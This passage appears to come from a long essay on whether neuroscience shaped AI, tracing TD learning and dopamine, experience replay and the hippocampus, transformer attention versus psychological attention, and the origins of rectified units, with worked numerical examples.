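Dabney and colleagues used recordings that Uchida's laboratory had already made. In 2016 the laboratory had emphasised how similar the cells' responses were, and the differences looked meaningful only in light of a theory from AI. This illustrates Gershman's point that nobody can find a computational principle just by looking at neural data. In 2025 two teams reported in *Nature* that dopamine cells also differ in how steeply they discount later rewards.

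### The challenge to the prediction-error account

Some dopamine recordings have never fitted the simplest TD model. If the juice comes early, for example, the model predicts that the cells will pause at the usual time, but they do not. Theorists can fix this by changing how the model represents time, but the theory becomes harder to refute if they can keep adjusting such an important part.

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed in *Science* that dopamine helps animals look back from a reward and work out what caused it. A TD learner estimates how likely a reward is after a cue. In their model, the animal also tracks how often the cue came before the reward and uses this to infer causes. They reported that their model explained dopamine release in mice better than TD learning did in several experiments designed to distinguish the two models.

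Lechen Qian and colleagues, including Uchida and Gershman, defended TD learning in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. They gave mice extra rewards between trials, which weakened both the animals' behavioral response and their dopamine response to the original cue. Both responses weakened much less when another cue signaled the extra rewards. A TD model with a suitable representation of the time between trials explained these results, but Namboodiri's model did not.

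Namboodiri's laboratory has also found that mice need about a tenth as many trials to learn when rewards come ten times further apart, which standard TD learning does not predict. In 2025 Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues described other dopamine cells, whose signals in one part of the mouse brain seem to reflect how unexpected an action is, regardless of its value.

Prediction error is still the leading explanation of many dopamine signals, but the idea that all dopamine cells broadcast a single TD error now looks wrong. TD learning remains useful to engineers because its usefulness never depended on how dopamine works.

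### TD errors in current AI

Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which became famous in 1992, combined TD learning with a neural network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the program played backgammon against itself and used backpropagation to reduce its TD errors, until it could compete with top human players. The same combination was unstable on many other problems until DeepMind's Atari agent of 2013.

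Programs that play games or control simulated bodies still rely heavily on TD errors. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples, and it trains its value estimates partly on its own later estimates. In the same year, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind used a computer search to find a reinforcement learning rule, and the resulting rule seemed to use later predictions as targets for earlier ones. This is only limited evidence that engineers would have found TD learning without psychology, because the researchers designed a search that could easily discover such a rule.

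TD errors are less important for language models. ACM counts ChatGPT's training on human feedback among the successes of reinforcement learning. The usual early method for this, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict an answer's final score from the text so far. The training program calculates a TD error for each word or part of a word and uses these errors to estimate which words or parts contributed to the score.

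Many newer methods have no critic. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced one of them, group relative policy optimization, in 2024 and used it to train its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025. The model writes several answers to each question, and the program compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two of four answers to a maths problem are right, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the average is 0.5. Every word in an answer then gets the same credit, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. This avoids training a critic, which is often about as large as the language model itself. The method still involves trial and error in Thorndike's sense, but it doesn't use learned value estimates or TD errors.

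A program with a critic may not rely much on TD learning either. If the program adds up all the later errors in an answer without discounting, the predictions in between cancel out, just as each row of the table above adds up to 1, the value of the juice. Some developers of reasoning models train their critics this way, so they use little of Sutton's method.

Critics may still prove useful in language models. In April 2025 researchers at ByteDance reported that a model trained with a carefully trained critic scored about 60% on a difficult American mathematics examination, while a leading method without a critic scored 50%. Both approaches remain in use, but AI companies publish too little for outsiders to tell how much TD learning contributed to the best language models of 2026.

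## Experience replay and the hippocampus

Many early reinforcement learning programs adjusted their predictions once after each step and then discarded the experience. Experience replay stores experiences so that the program can learn from them repeatedly. DeepMind's Atari agent needed it to combine TD learning with a deep network. Hassabis and colleagues say that experience replay was directly inspired by theories of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories of events. But an engineer had described the method more than 20 years before DeepMind used it.

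### How the algorithm works

The agent estimates a value for each action it could take, which is the total discounted reward it expects to follow. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a convolutional network that took in the last four screen images and produced one value for each action. At every step the program did four things:

1. It took the action with the highest value, or sometimes a random one so that it kept exploring.
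2. It stored the transition, meaning the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation, in a memory that held the latest million.
3. It drew 32 stored transitions at random.
4. It used backpropagation to move the network's value for each of those actions towards a target:

target = reward + (discount × highest value in the next situation)

Suppose a stored action earned a reward of 1, the discount is 0.99 and the best action in the next situation has a value of 10. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the network gives the stored action a value of 9, the TD error is 1.9. When the program draws the same transition again much later, the network's values have changed, so the network can learn something new from that transition.

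Replay reduces waste, because each step adds one transition to memory and trains on 32, so the program uses each one about 32 times on average before newer ones replace it. Replay also breaks up correlations in the data. The agent acted on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames a second, so 32 consecutive steps would cover only about two seconds of play. A network trained on them would fit those two seconds and could make its values less accurate in the rest of the game, because it uses the same weights for every situation. The agent's behaviour can make this worse, since if it starts to prefer moving left, most of its new data will come from the left of the screen, which can keep it stuck in a bad strategy. Random draws from a large memory mix transitions from many situations and many earlier versions of the agent's behaviour.

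### Lin's engineering source

Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was already using the name "experience replay" in a conference paper, *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1991). *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) gave a full account and defined an experience as the same four items that DeepMind later stored. The agent remembers its experiences and presents them to its learning algorithm as if they were happening again.

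Lin thought it wasteful to use an experience only once, since some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage a robot, are costly. He also suggested replaying a sequence backwards. Suppose an agent makes three moves to reach a reward of 1, all values start at zero, the discount is 1 and each update halves the error. After one attempt, the last move has a value of 0.5 and the other two are still at zero. Replaying the moves in their original order gives values of 0, 0.25 and 0.75. Replaying them in reverse instead gives 0.19, 0.38 and 0.75, so the first move already gets some credit for the reward.

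Lin tested replay in a simulated world of 25 × 25 squares, in which an agent had to collect 15 pieces of food and avoid four enemies. After each game, the agent replayed between 4 and 12 of its last 100 games, favouring recent ones. Replay made learning much faster, though in some tests the agents without it had largely caught up by the end. It also worked better than having the agent learn a model of the world and practise on imagined moves. Lin argued that this was because a collection of past experiences is already a model of the world. He warned that replay could do harm if the world's rules changed, or if the agent trained on the same experience too often.

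Lin cited no research on the hippocampus, sleep or replay in the brain. The closest of his 30 references is a chapter on reinforcement learning by Barto, Sutton and Christopher Watkins in a book on computational neuroscience. He presented experience replay as related to planning and to dynamic programming, a mathematical method that calculates the value of a situation from the values of those that can follow it.

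### Recordings from sleeping rats

The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Wilson and McNaughton (1994), in *Reactivation of Hippocampal Ensemble Memories During Sleep*, recorded from large groups of these cells in three rats while they moved around and while they slept before and afterwards. Cells that had fired together because they responded to overlapping places were more likely to fire together in the later sleep than in the earlier one. Active cells that responded to separate places did not show this increase. The effect faded gradually as the rats slept.

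Wilson and McNaughton thought the reactivation might result from synaptic changes during the earlier behaviour. Their experiment did not show that rats need the reactivation to learn. Better evidence came in 2009, when Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity that accompany replay in sleeping rats, and the rats became worse at learning a maze.

Biologists had earlier hints of replay. In 1989 Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson reported that hippocampal cells that had been very active while a rat was awake fired more during its later sleep, so it isn't quite true that engineers discovered replay first. But Lin doesn't seem to have used this work, which is a stronger reason to doubt that experience replay came from biology.

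### Complementary learning systems

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) tries to explain why damage to the hippocampal system disrupts recent memories but leaves old ones intact. It proposes that the hippocampus stores a new memory quickly and then reinstates it in the neocortex many times. Each reinstatement changes the neocortex a little, until the memory no longer depends on the hippocampus.

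Their explanation for this arrangement came largely from artificial networks. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and found that learning the second task soon erased the first. McClelland and colleagues reproduced the problem with a network trained on facts about plants and animals. When they then trained it only on facts about penguins, which are birds that swim but cannot fly, it learned quickly but became less accurate about other animals. It learned more slowly when they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, but it retained what it had learned before. They argued that the neocortex needs the same mixing, and that a separate, fast-learning memory makes it possible.

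| Year | Engineering | Brain research and psychology |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | – | Sleep recordings by Pavlides and Winson; forgetting in networks shown by McCloskey and Cohen |
| 1991–1992 | Experience replay described and tested by Lin | – |
| 1994 | – | Joint reactivation in sleep reported by Wilson and McNaughton |
| 1995 | – | Complementary learning systems theory of McClelland and colleagues |
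| 2013 | First Atari paper, citing Lin for replay | – |
| 2015 | Fuller Atari paper, citing Lin and brain research | – |

### The Atari agent

In 2013 Mnih and colleagues justified replay only by its effects on training, saying that it reuses data, breaks up correlations and prevents feedback loops. They credited the technique to Lin's doctoral work, and none of their 26 references is to brain research. Co-author Martin Riedmiller had already published a method in 2005 that repeatedly retrained a network on a stored set of transitions. Their 2013 agent outperformed earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and beat an expert human player on three.

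DeepMind published a fuller account in *Nature* in 2015, covering 49 games. Its authors now included Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, who had both studied the hippocampus as neuroscientists. The paper called experience replay "biologically inspired" and cited Lin, the complementary learning systems theory and a review of hippocampal replay. The basic method of storing transitions and sampling them at random was the same as in 2013.

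The 2015 agent also used a target network, a copy of the main network, to calculate the targets. The program updates the copy only occasionally, so the targets don't shift every time the main network learns. DeepMind tested the agent with and without each component. David Silver, one of the agent's developers, gave the scores in slides for the machine learning conference ICLR (2015).

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
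|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Adding replay to a version of the agent that already had a target network multiplied its score by about 30 on Breakout, 7 on Enduro and 2.6 to 2.9 on the other games. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* was therefore justified in calling replay critical to the agent's success. The target network also mattered, and on Seaquest it alone helped more than replay alone. Replay passes the ablation test that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's two modules failed, but the scores do not show where DeepMind got the idea.

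### Invention and adoption

Brain research may have influenced DeepMind's decision to use replay, though it had no visible part in the invention. Hassabis and Kumaran could well have encouraged the team to try replay because they thought the hippocampus did something similar. The 2013 paper cites no brain research, but that doesn't rule out an influence, since it didn't cite Hubel and Wiesel for its convolutional network either.

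Documents from the time favour the engineering explanation. "Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2013) cited Lin, gave reasons close to his, and was co-written by someone who had worked on a similar method. Hassabis was not a co-author, and the biological explanation appeared in print only after the agent had succeeded. DeepMind does not seem to have published an earlier argument for replay based on the hippocampus. For now, it is reasonable to credit Lin with the invention and to treat the brain's role in its adoption as plausible but unproven.

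The evidence that experience replay resembles the neuroscience is stronger than the evidence that it was derived from it. Random sampling mixes old experiences with new ones, which the brain must also do according to complementary learning systems theory. But psychologists had learned why mixing matters by studying forgetting in artificial networks, so if the theory did influence DeepMind, part of that influence came from research on artificial networks. DeepMind's agent also leaves out much of what biologists know about replay. Hippocampal cells tend to replay whole sequences of places in order, at high speed, whereas the agent draws single transitions from unrelated moments.

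Lin's backward replay is a closer match to replay in the hippocampus, though the two were discovered independently. Lin recommended replaying experiences in reverse order because it spreads credit for a reward to earlier actions faster. About 15 years later, in 2006, David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that place cells in rats that had just run along a track replayed the route in reverse while the animals rested.

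### Choosing what to replay

The first Atari agent sampled all its memories with equal probability, although some have more to teach than others. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind proposed replaying transitions with large TD errors more often, in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015). The probability of choosing a transition is

probability = (size of its error)^α ÷ (sum of (size of error)^α over all stored transitions)

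If three transitions have errors of 4, 1 and 1, setting α to 1 gives them probabilities of 67%, 17% and 17%. Setting it to 0.5 gives 50%, 25% and 25%, and setting it to 0 makes them equal. The program also makes smaller changes for the transitions it samples more often, to correct for the bias that uneven sampling introduces. This version beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. DeepMind researchers later combined six improvements to the Atari agent and tested it with each one removed in turn. Prioritized replay was among the improvements whose removal lowered performance the most.

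*Prioritized Experience Replay* cites evidence that rodents replay rewarding or surprising experiences more often. But Mnih and colleagues had already suggested in 2013 that an agent should favour the transitions it could learn most from. They compared this to prioritized sweeping, a planning method that Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson published in 1993. Neuroscientists have since borrowed the idea. In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw used a theory closely related to prioritized sweeping to explain which places rats replay and in what order.

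### Agents without replay

TD-Gammon learned backgammon without a replay memory. In 2016 DeepMind's A3C agent instead broke up correlations by running many copies of a game at once, so that updates came from different situations. It outperformed the company's earlier Atari agents without storing old experience. In 2024 Matteo Gallici and colleagues showed that a relative of the Atari agent could learn stably without replay or a target network if it played many games in parallel and normalized the activity inside its network. That same year, Mohamed Elsayed, Gautham Vasan and Rupam Mahmood described agents that learned from each experience once, in order, and then discarded it.

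These results suggest that replay is one of several ways to stabilize learning, so deep reinforcement learning would probably have developed without it, though perhaps later. But running many games at once is easy in a simulator and impossible for a single robot, so replay still has the advantage Lin claimed for it when experience is hard to collect.

### Replay in current systems

DreamerV3, the agent that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, trains its model of the world on stored experience. Language models use replay much less. In the usual forms of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes new answers, and the training program uses them for one or a few updates before discarding them. It discards them because old answers become less useful as the model changes, and generating new ones in parallel is practical. In 2025 Hongzhi Zhang and colleagues saved correct solutions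 and mixed them with new ones. This raised a small model's score on one set of competition problems from 77.0% to 82.2%, and on another from 38.2% to 39.9%.

Replay matters more in continual learning, where a network must learn new tasks without losing old abilities. In 2019 Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias trained networks to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, then tested them on all ten. Networks trained with elastic weight consolidation, the method inspired by lasting changes at synapses, scored about 20%, roughly what a network would score if it could recognise only the last two digits. Networks that were also trained on generated examples of the earlier digits scored over 90%.

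Developers of language models use a simple form of replay for the same reason, often mixing in some old text when they continue training a model on new text. Adam Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2024 that 5% old text was enough when the new text was similar, while a switch from English to German needed 25%. With suitable learning rates, the updated models did about as well as models retrained from scratch on all the text. Replay may not always be necessary for language models, though. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found that a model forgot less when it learned by reinforcement from its own new answers than when it learned to imitate answers from others.

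## Attention in psychology and attention in transformers

Every transformer depends on attention. The word comes from psychology, where it has several meanings. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, identifies their common core as the flexible control of limited computational resources. In a transformer, attention is a way of calculating a weighted average. Some artificial networks with attention developed from research on how people look at things, but the transformer's mechanism comes from machine translation.

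### Selective attention in people

In the 1950s the psychologist Donald Broadbent played three digits to a listener's left ear and, at the same time, three different digits to the right. Most people repeated all the digits from one ear before any from the other, although they had arrived in pairs. To explain such results, Broadbent proposed in *Perception and Communication* (1958) that the senses take in everything at once, but the system that works out what a message means can handle only one at a time. A filter therefore selects a message by a simple physical property, such as the ear it reaches or the pitch of the voice. *Attention Is Cognitive Unison*, a philosophical study, credits the book with setting the agenda for decades of work on attention.

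The filter turned out to let some unattended information through. In 1959 Neville Moray found that about a third of listeners noticed their own name in a message they were ignoring. Anne Treisman suggested that the filter weakens unattended messages instead of blocking them.

In later work on vision, Treisman and Garry Gelade reported in 1980 that people find a blue letter among brown and green ones about equally fast however many letters there are. Finding a green T among green Xs and brown Ts was harder, because only the combination of colour and shape marks the target. Each extra letter added roughly 30 milliseconds to the search, and about twice as much when there was no target. This ratio would be expected if people checked the letters one by one, because they could stop when they found the target, on average halfway through. According to Treisman's feature integration theory, the visual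 system registers simple features everywhere in parallel, but it needs attention to join them into objects, one place at a time. Later experiments found many searches that fell between these two patterns, so the division is less sharp than she proposed.

### What attention does to neurons

To study attention in single neurons, researchers train a monkey to stare at a central point while a cue marks another place as relevant. The image on the retina stays the same, so any change in firing must come from attention. Lindsay reports that neurons representing the cued place typically fire 20–30% more, with larger effects in later visual areas. Attention to a colour strengthens the responses of neurons that prefer that colour and weakens those of neurons that prefer very different ones, across the whole visual field.

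In 2009 John Reynolds and David Heeger explained many of these effects with a model in which neurons compete:

response = (attention × input) ÷ (constant + sum of attention × input over the competing neurons)

Suppose two objects each supply an input of 10 and the constant is 5. Without attention, each response is 10 ÷ (10 + 10 + 5) = 0.4. If attention multiplies the first input by 1.5, the responses become 15 ÷ (15 + 10 + 5) = 0.5 and 10 ÷ (15 + 10 + 5) ≈ 0.33. The response to the attended object rises by a quarter, and the response to the other object falls by a sixth.

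### The bottleneck in translation

The neural translation systems of 2014 used two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one word at a time and keep a running summary. The first, the encoder, compressed the original sentence into a fixed-length vector, which was the same size for a sentence of five words as for one of fifty. The second, the decoder, wrote the translation from that vector.

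In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that this vector was a bottleneck. One long test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients, based on his status as a health care worker. The older design translated the beginning well but ended with a French phrase meaning "based on his state of health".

Their system kept a separate vector for every word of the original. To write each new word, it did four things:

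1. A small network compared the decoder's current state with each of these vectors and gave each one an alignment score.
2. A function called softmax turned the scores into weights that added up to 1, using the same exponential formula as modern Hopfield networks.
3. The decoder averaged the vectors using these weights.
4. It chose the next word from this average, its own state and the word it had just written.

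When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the largest weight went first to "Area" and then moved back a word at a time. When it wrote the "l'" of "l'homme", it gave weight to both "the" and "man", because the form of the French article depends on the noun. The training data was not labeled with which words corresponded. Every step is differentiable, so backpropagation could train the alignment along with the rest of the system.

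Bahdanau and colleagues measured quality by BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. The older design scored 17.8 and the new one 26.8. The new one also did not get worse on sentences of 50 words or more. Replacing the average with the encoder's final state turns the new design back into the old one, so the comparison is close to an ablation of attention. An established system without neural networks at its core scored 33.3, but a version of the new design with more training slightly beat it on sentences that contained no unfamiliar words.

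### Queries, keys and values

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent networks and kept the attention. In their transformer, the words of a single text also exchange information with one another, which is known as self-attention. The network multiplies the vector at each position by three sets of learned weights to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to set the weights, then averages the values:

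attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

The tables Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per position, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product is the sum of the products of corresponding entries.

This example uses three words from "the dog slept because it was tired", with invented vectors of two numbers each. The query for "it" is (2, 1).

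| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.73 | (4, 0) |
| slept | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.09 | (0, 4) |
| it | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.18 | (1, 1) |

The output is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 4) + 0.18 × (1, 1), or about (3.1, 0.5). This new vector for "it" contains mostly information from "dog". Vaswani and colleagues show parts of a trained transformer that seem to do this for the word "its".

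"Attention Is All You Need" divides the dot products of queries and keys by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key, for a numerical reason. Its keys have 64 entries. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the dot products have a variance of 64 and a typical size of 8. Softmax would then often give nearly all the weight to one position, which leaves almost no gradient to learn from. Dividing by 8 brings the typical size back to 1.

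Each layer ran eight such operations, called heads, side by side. A version with a single head scored 0.9 BLEU lower.

The transformer's designers dropped recurrence mainly for speed. A recurrent network has to process words one at a time. During training, a transformer can process all positions at once, which suits graphics processors. The basic model trained in 12 hours on eight of these processors and beat every previously published system at translating English into German. A larger model scored 28.4 BLEU, more than two points above the previous best.

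### Comparing the two

| | Selective attention in people | Attention in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Only part of what reaches the senses gets full processing | Every permitted position takes part, with weights that add up to 1 |
| Serial or parallel | Parallel for simple features, often serial for combinations | Parallel across positions |
| Control | Goals and instructions, as well as striking sights and sounds | Queries and keys computed from the text |
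| Cost | Worse processing of what is unattended, and delays after switching tasks | A number of comparisons that grows with the square of the text's length |

The most important difference between the two kinds of attention is capacity. Broadbent proposed a filter because a later stage of human processing cannot handle every input. A standard transformer calculates a query, a key and a value for every position and compares each position with all the others, or with all the earlier ones when it generates text. A word with a low weight gets as much computation as any other, so attention does not reduce the amount of computation. A full comparison of 1,000 positions takes a million scores per head, and 10,000 positions take 100 million. *Attention as Interpretable Information Processing in Machine Learning Systems* points out that machines do not necessarily share the limits that explain attention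 in people.

The weights compete in a sense, because they must add up to 1. Softmax therefore resembles Reynolds and Heeger's model, where a stronger response to one object weakens the response to another. But softmax only sets how much each input contributes to an average. The 2014 translation system is somewhat closer to attention in psychology, since its decoder received only one averaged vector at a time. Lindsay describes this as a bottleneck that the system refills for each word.

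She also thinks that self-attention has less in common with biological attention than the 2014 system did. It relies less on recurrence and has no obvious top-down signal that reflects the needs of the task. In psychology, it may be closest to priming, in which one stimulus changes how people process the next. This is less clear for a modern chatbot, because the user's instruction is part of the text and can affect the attention weights on everything after it.

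Engineers have since limited how much of a text transformers attend to, in order to save money. In September 2025 DeepSeek released a language model, V3.2-Exp, in which a small scoring network quickly compares each position with all earlier ones. The main attention operation then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. This quick search of everything, followed by more intensive processing of a selection, resembles Treisman's theory. But the expense of processing long texts is enough to explain the design, so the engineers seem to have arrived at it independently.

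### Networks that move their eyes

Another line of work was explicitly modelled on human attention. People see sharply only in the fovea, so they move their eyes several times a second. In 1998 Laurent Itti, Christof Koch and Ernst Niebur published a program that selected where to look. It computed 42 maps of local contrast in colour, brightness and orientation, combined them into a single "saliency map" and selected the point with the highest value. It then suppressed that point so that it could select another. Human observers similarly tend not to look straight back at a place they have just inspected. Itti, Koch and Niebur built on an earlier neural model by Koch and Shimon Ullman and related their program to feature integration theory.

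Itti and his colleagues specified the rule for choosing a location in advance, whereas Larochelle and Hinton (2010), in *Learning to combine foveal glimpses with a third-order Boltzmann machine*, had a network learn it. The network's artificial retina was sharp over only a small area, so it needed several fixations to recognise a shape, and it combined the information from each fixation with its location. It did at least as well as a model trained on whole images.

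Volodymyr Mnih, the lead author of the Atari papers, and colleagues extended this approach in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014). At each step their network received a sharp patch of the image with blurred surroundings, updated its internal state and chose where to look next. Looking at one place and ignoring the rest is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient, so they trained the network by reinforcement learning. They cited Itti's model, Larochelle and Hinton's paper and studies of human eye movements.

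These models pass the tests of order, transmission and content. They also have a real shortage of capacity, because the network never processes the whole image in detail. Hassabis et al. are right to credit research on primate vision for these models. They report that the network learned to ignore clutter and that the computation it needed grew slowly with the size of the image.

Glimpses did not become the standard way to process images; convolutional networks and vision transformers take in the whole picture. In 2015 Kelvin Xu and colleagues, including Cho and Bengio, compared the two kinds of attention in a program that wrote captions for pictures. "Soft" attention averaged over all parts of the picture, as in translation, and "hard" attention chose one part. Lindsay notes that the hard version did somewhat better but was more difficult to train.

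### Where the translation mechanism came from

Dzmitry Bahdanau described the origin of his mechanism in an email to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who published it in December 2024. Bahdanau had joined Bengio's laboratory in Montreal as an intern, and he doubted that a whole sentence could fit into one vector. He first imagined two cursors, one moving through the original sentence and one through the translation. That was too hard to program in full in the five weeks left of his internship, so he tried making both cursors advance together. This worked to some extent, but he found it inelegant. He then thought of letting the decoder learn where to put the cursor, and used softmax and a weighted average to do it.

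He recalled that part of the inspiration came from translation exercises at school, when his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts. Anybody who has translated a sentence could make this observation about attention without knowing any psychology or neuroscience. He also said he had worked independently of some relevant cognitive science papers from earlier decades.

Bahdanau wrote the email about eight years later, so his memory may have simplified the story, but the paper supports his account. It calls the system "RNNsearch" and discusses alignment, a standard problem in machine translation. It compares the method with one that Alex Graves had used to generate handwriting, in which the focus could only move forwards. It cites no psychology or brain research. Cho also remembers it as Bahdanau's idea. According to SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI*,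 he recalled Bahdanau arriving one morning and working through the mechanism on paper.

The mechanism was working before anyone called it attention. Bahdanau said that Bengio added the word to the paper's conclusion during one of the final revisions. In the last version, the word appears instead in the description of the decoder, after the equations, where the paper says that the weights "intuitively" implement attention. Bengio may have had the psychological idea in mind, or the glimpse models that were already using the word. He was interested in psychological theories of attention by 2017, when he based a proposal on a theory of consciousness in which attention selects what enters working memory.

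Psychology therefore supplied the word, and perhaps some of the analogies people later drew from it, but it fails the test of transmission for the mechanism itself. Vaswani and colleagues cite Bahdanau's paper for the attention they adapted in the transformer, and none of their 40 references is to psychology or neuroscience.

Other researchers were close to the same idea. About six weeks after Bahdanau's paper, Graves and two DeepMind colleagues published the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate memory, which it read by taking a weighted average of the stored vectors. Bahdanau considered this exactly the same idea. Graves and his colleagues discussed psychological research on working memory, which may have led them to the operation that Bahdanau's group had just arrived at by working on translation. Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook published a related design at about the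 same time. Bahdanau thought the idea was nearly obvious and would soon have been found without any of these groups. He is probably right, since three versions appeared in one autumn.

### Competing claims about the brain's role

Hassabis et al. trace the influence of neuroscience beyond the glimpse models. They write that attention can also turn inwards, to the contents of memory, that this idea from neuroscience has inspired work in AI, and that such mechanisms helped to produce recent successes in machine translation, with Bahdanau's paper as their example. Their description of what the mechanism does is reasonable, but their account of its origin conflicts with both the paper and Bahdanau's recollection.

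*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* makes the more modest claim that attention in the brain "loosely inspired" attention-based networks. It cites four papers in support: Itti's saliency program, Larochelle and Hinton's glimpse model, Xu's image-captioning model and "Attention Is All You Need". The claim is true of the first two and partly true of the third, but the citations make it look as if the transformer also came from research on eye movements. A few pages later, the same paper uses self-attention as an example of how AI differs from the brain, because transformers lack the recurrent circuits that brains use to process sequences. The description of the NeurIPS workshop *All Things Attention* similarly generalises that cognitive attention inspired machine learning researchers to add attention to their models.

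Adam Marblestone co-signed the NeuroAI paper, but he also wrote in Asterisk that the transformer owes little to the brain. The two statements are just about compatible, since a loose inspiration may amount to very little. He makes the Asterisk remark in passing and gives no evidence, but the history of the translation mechanism supports it. Brain research influenced the transformer mostly through its influence on neural networks in general.

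More recently, researchers have applied the idea from AI to neuroscience. In 2025 Gershman, Ila Fiete and Kazuki Irie proposed in the journal *Neuron* that human memory also separates keys from values. On their account, the hippocampus stores keys that make memories easy to tell apart, and the neocortex stores the detailed content. If experiments support this, engineers will again have had the mechanism first, although networks with separate keys and values will also resemble the brain more than their designers intended.

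## Rectified units, normalization, dropout and sparse coding

People who credit neuroscience with AI's progress often cite small operations inside deep networks, as well as large structures such as attention and convolution. Four of these operations resemble something in biology, but not all of them came from it. Rectified units output zero until their input passes a threshold, normalization keeps a layer's activity within a useful range, dropout switches off random units during training, and sparse coding describes each input with only a few active features.

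### Rectified units

The formula for the rectifier is

output = max(0, input)

The biological claim is that a nerve cell behaves roughly like a rectified unit, because it stays silent below a threshold, fires faster as its input grows, and can't fire at a negative rate.

Alston Householder used a function with the rectifier's shape in 1941 in a mathematical theory of nerve fibres. Kunihiko Fukushima used it in 1969 in a network that picked out lines and curves in images, and again in the neocognitron. So the rectifier began as a model of nerve cells. Engineers came to value it mainly for its effect on gradients, but that can't have been Fukushima's reason for choosing it, because he didn't train his networks by backpropagation.

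Histories of the rectifier often cite a silicon chip as its biological source. *Digital selection and analogue amplification coexist in a cortex-inspired silicon circuit* (Hahnloser, Sarpeshkar and colleagues, 2000) described the chip, which had a ring of 16 artificial excitatory neurons around one inhibitory neuron. When two places on the ring received input, the circuit selected one, amplified it and suppressed the other, much as neurons in the cortex respond to an attended object. Sebastian Seung, one of the team, told MIT News that they had set out to mimic feedback in the cortex. The chip's neurons could not have negative outputs, because their transistor circuits let current flow in only one direction. The chip did not learn. The team wanted to explain how the cortex selects and amplifies signals.

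The rectifier became popular in deep learning after a series of experiments. In 2009 Kevin Jarrett and colleagues at New York University tested many combinations of components for recognising objects in photographs. They found that rectification and a form of normalization mattered more than anything else they tried. With both, a network with random, untrained detectors recognised almost 63% of images from 101 categories. They mostly used the absolute value, which turns −3 into 3, but also tried max(0, input). The encyclopedia article *Rectified linear unit* explains why either would help. If a detector outputs 3 at one edge and −3 at a neighbouring edge with opposite contrast, averaging the two gives 0 and both edges disappear. After max(0, input), the average is 1.5.

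A year later, Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, derived the rectifier from the random on-off units of a Boltzmann machine. They wanted a unit whose output could take more than two values, so they imagined replacing each on-off unit with infinitely many copies that had the same weights but were progressively harder to turn on. The copies subtract 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on from the input. If the input is 3, they turn on with probabilities of 0.92, 0.82, 0.62, 0.38, 0.18 and so on, which add up to about 3.05. If the input is −3, the total is about 0.05. The rectifier gives 3 and 0, which is nearly the same and much faster to compute.

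In a test on cluttered images of toys, a network with one hidden layer of rectified units misclassified 17.8% of the images, compared with 23.0% for on-off units. Even with pretraining, a network of on-off units misclassified 18.7%. Nair and Hinton remarked that their change made the units "far more interesting as models of real neurons", and they cited a 2003 paper by Hahnloser and colleagues for the mathematical properties of rectified units. The link to neuroscience is therefore documented, but the derivation does not use any fact about neurons.

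### The biological argument and the gradient argument

The strongest evidence that biology influenced the rectifier's adoption is *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011), which lists observations from neuroscience among the inspirations for the work. Estimates based on the brain's energy use suggest that only 1–4% of neurons are active at once, whereas a network of smooth S-shaped units with small starting weights has every unit active at half its maximum. Cortical neurons also rarely fire at their maximum rate, so a function that keeps rising describes them better than one that levels off.

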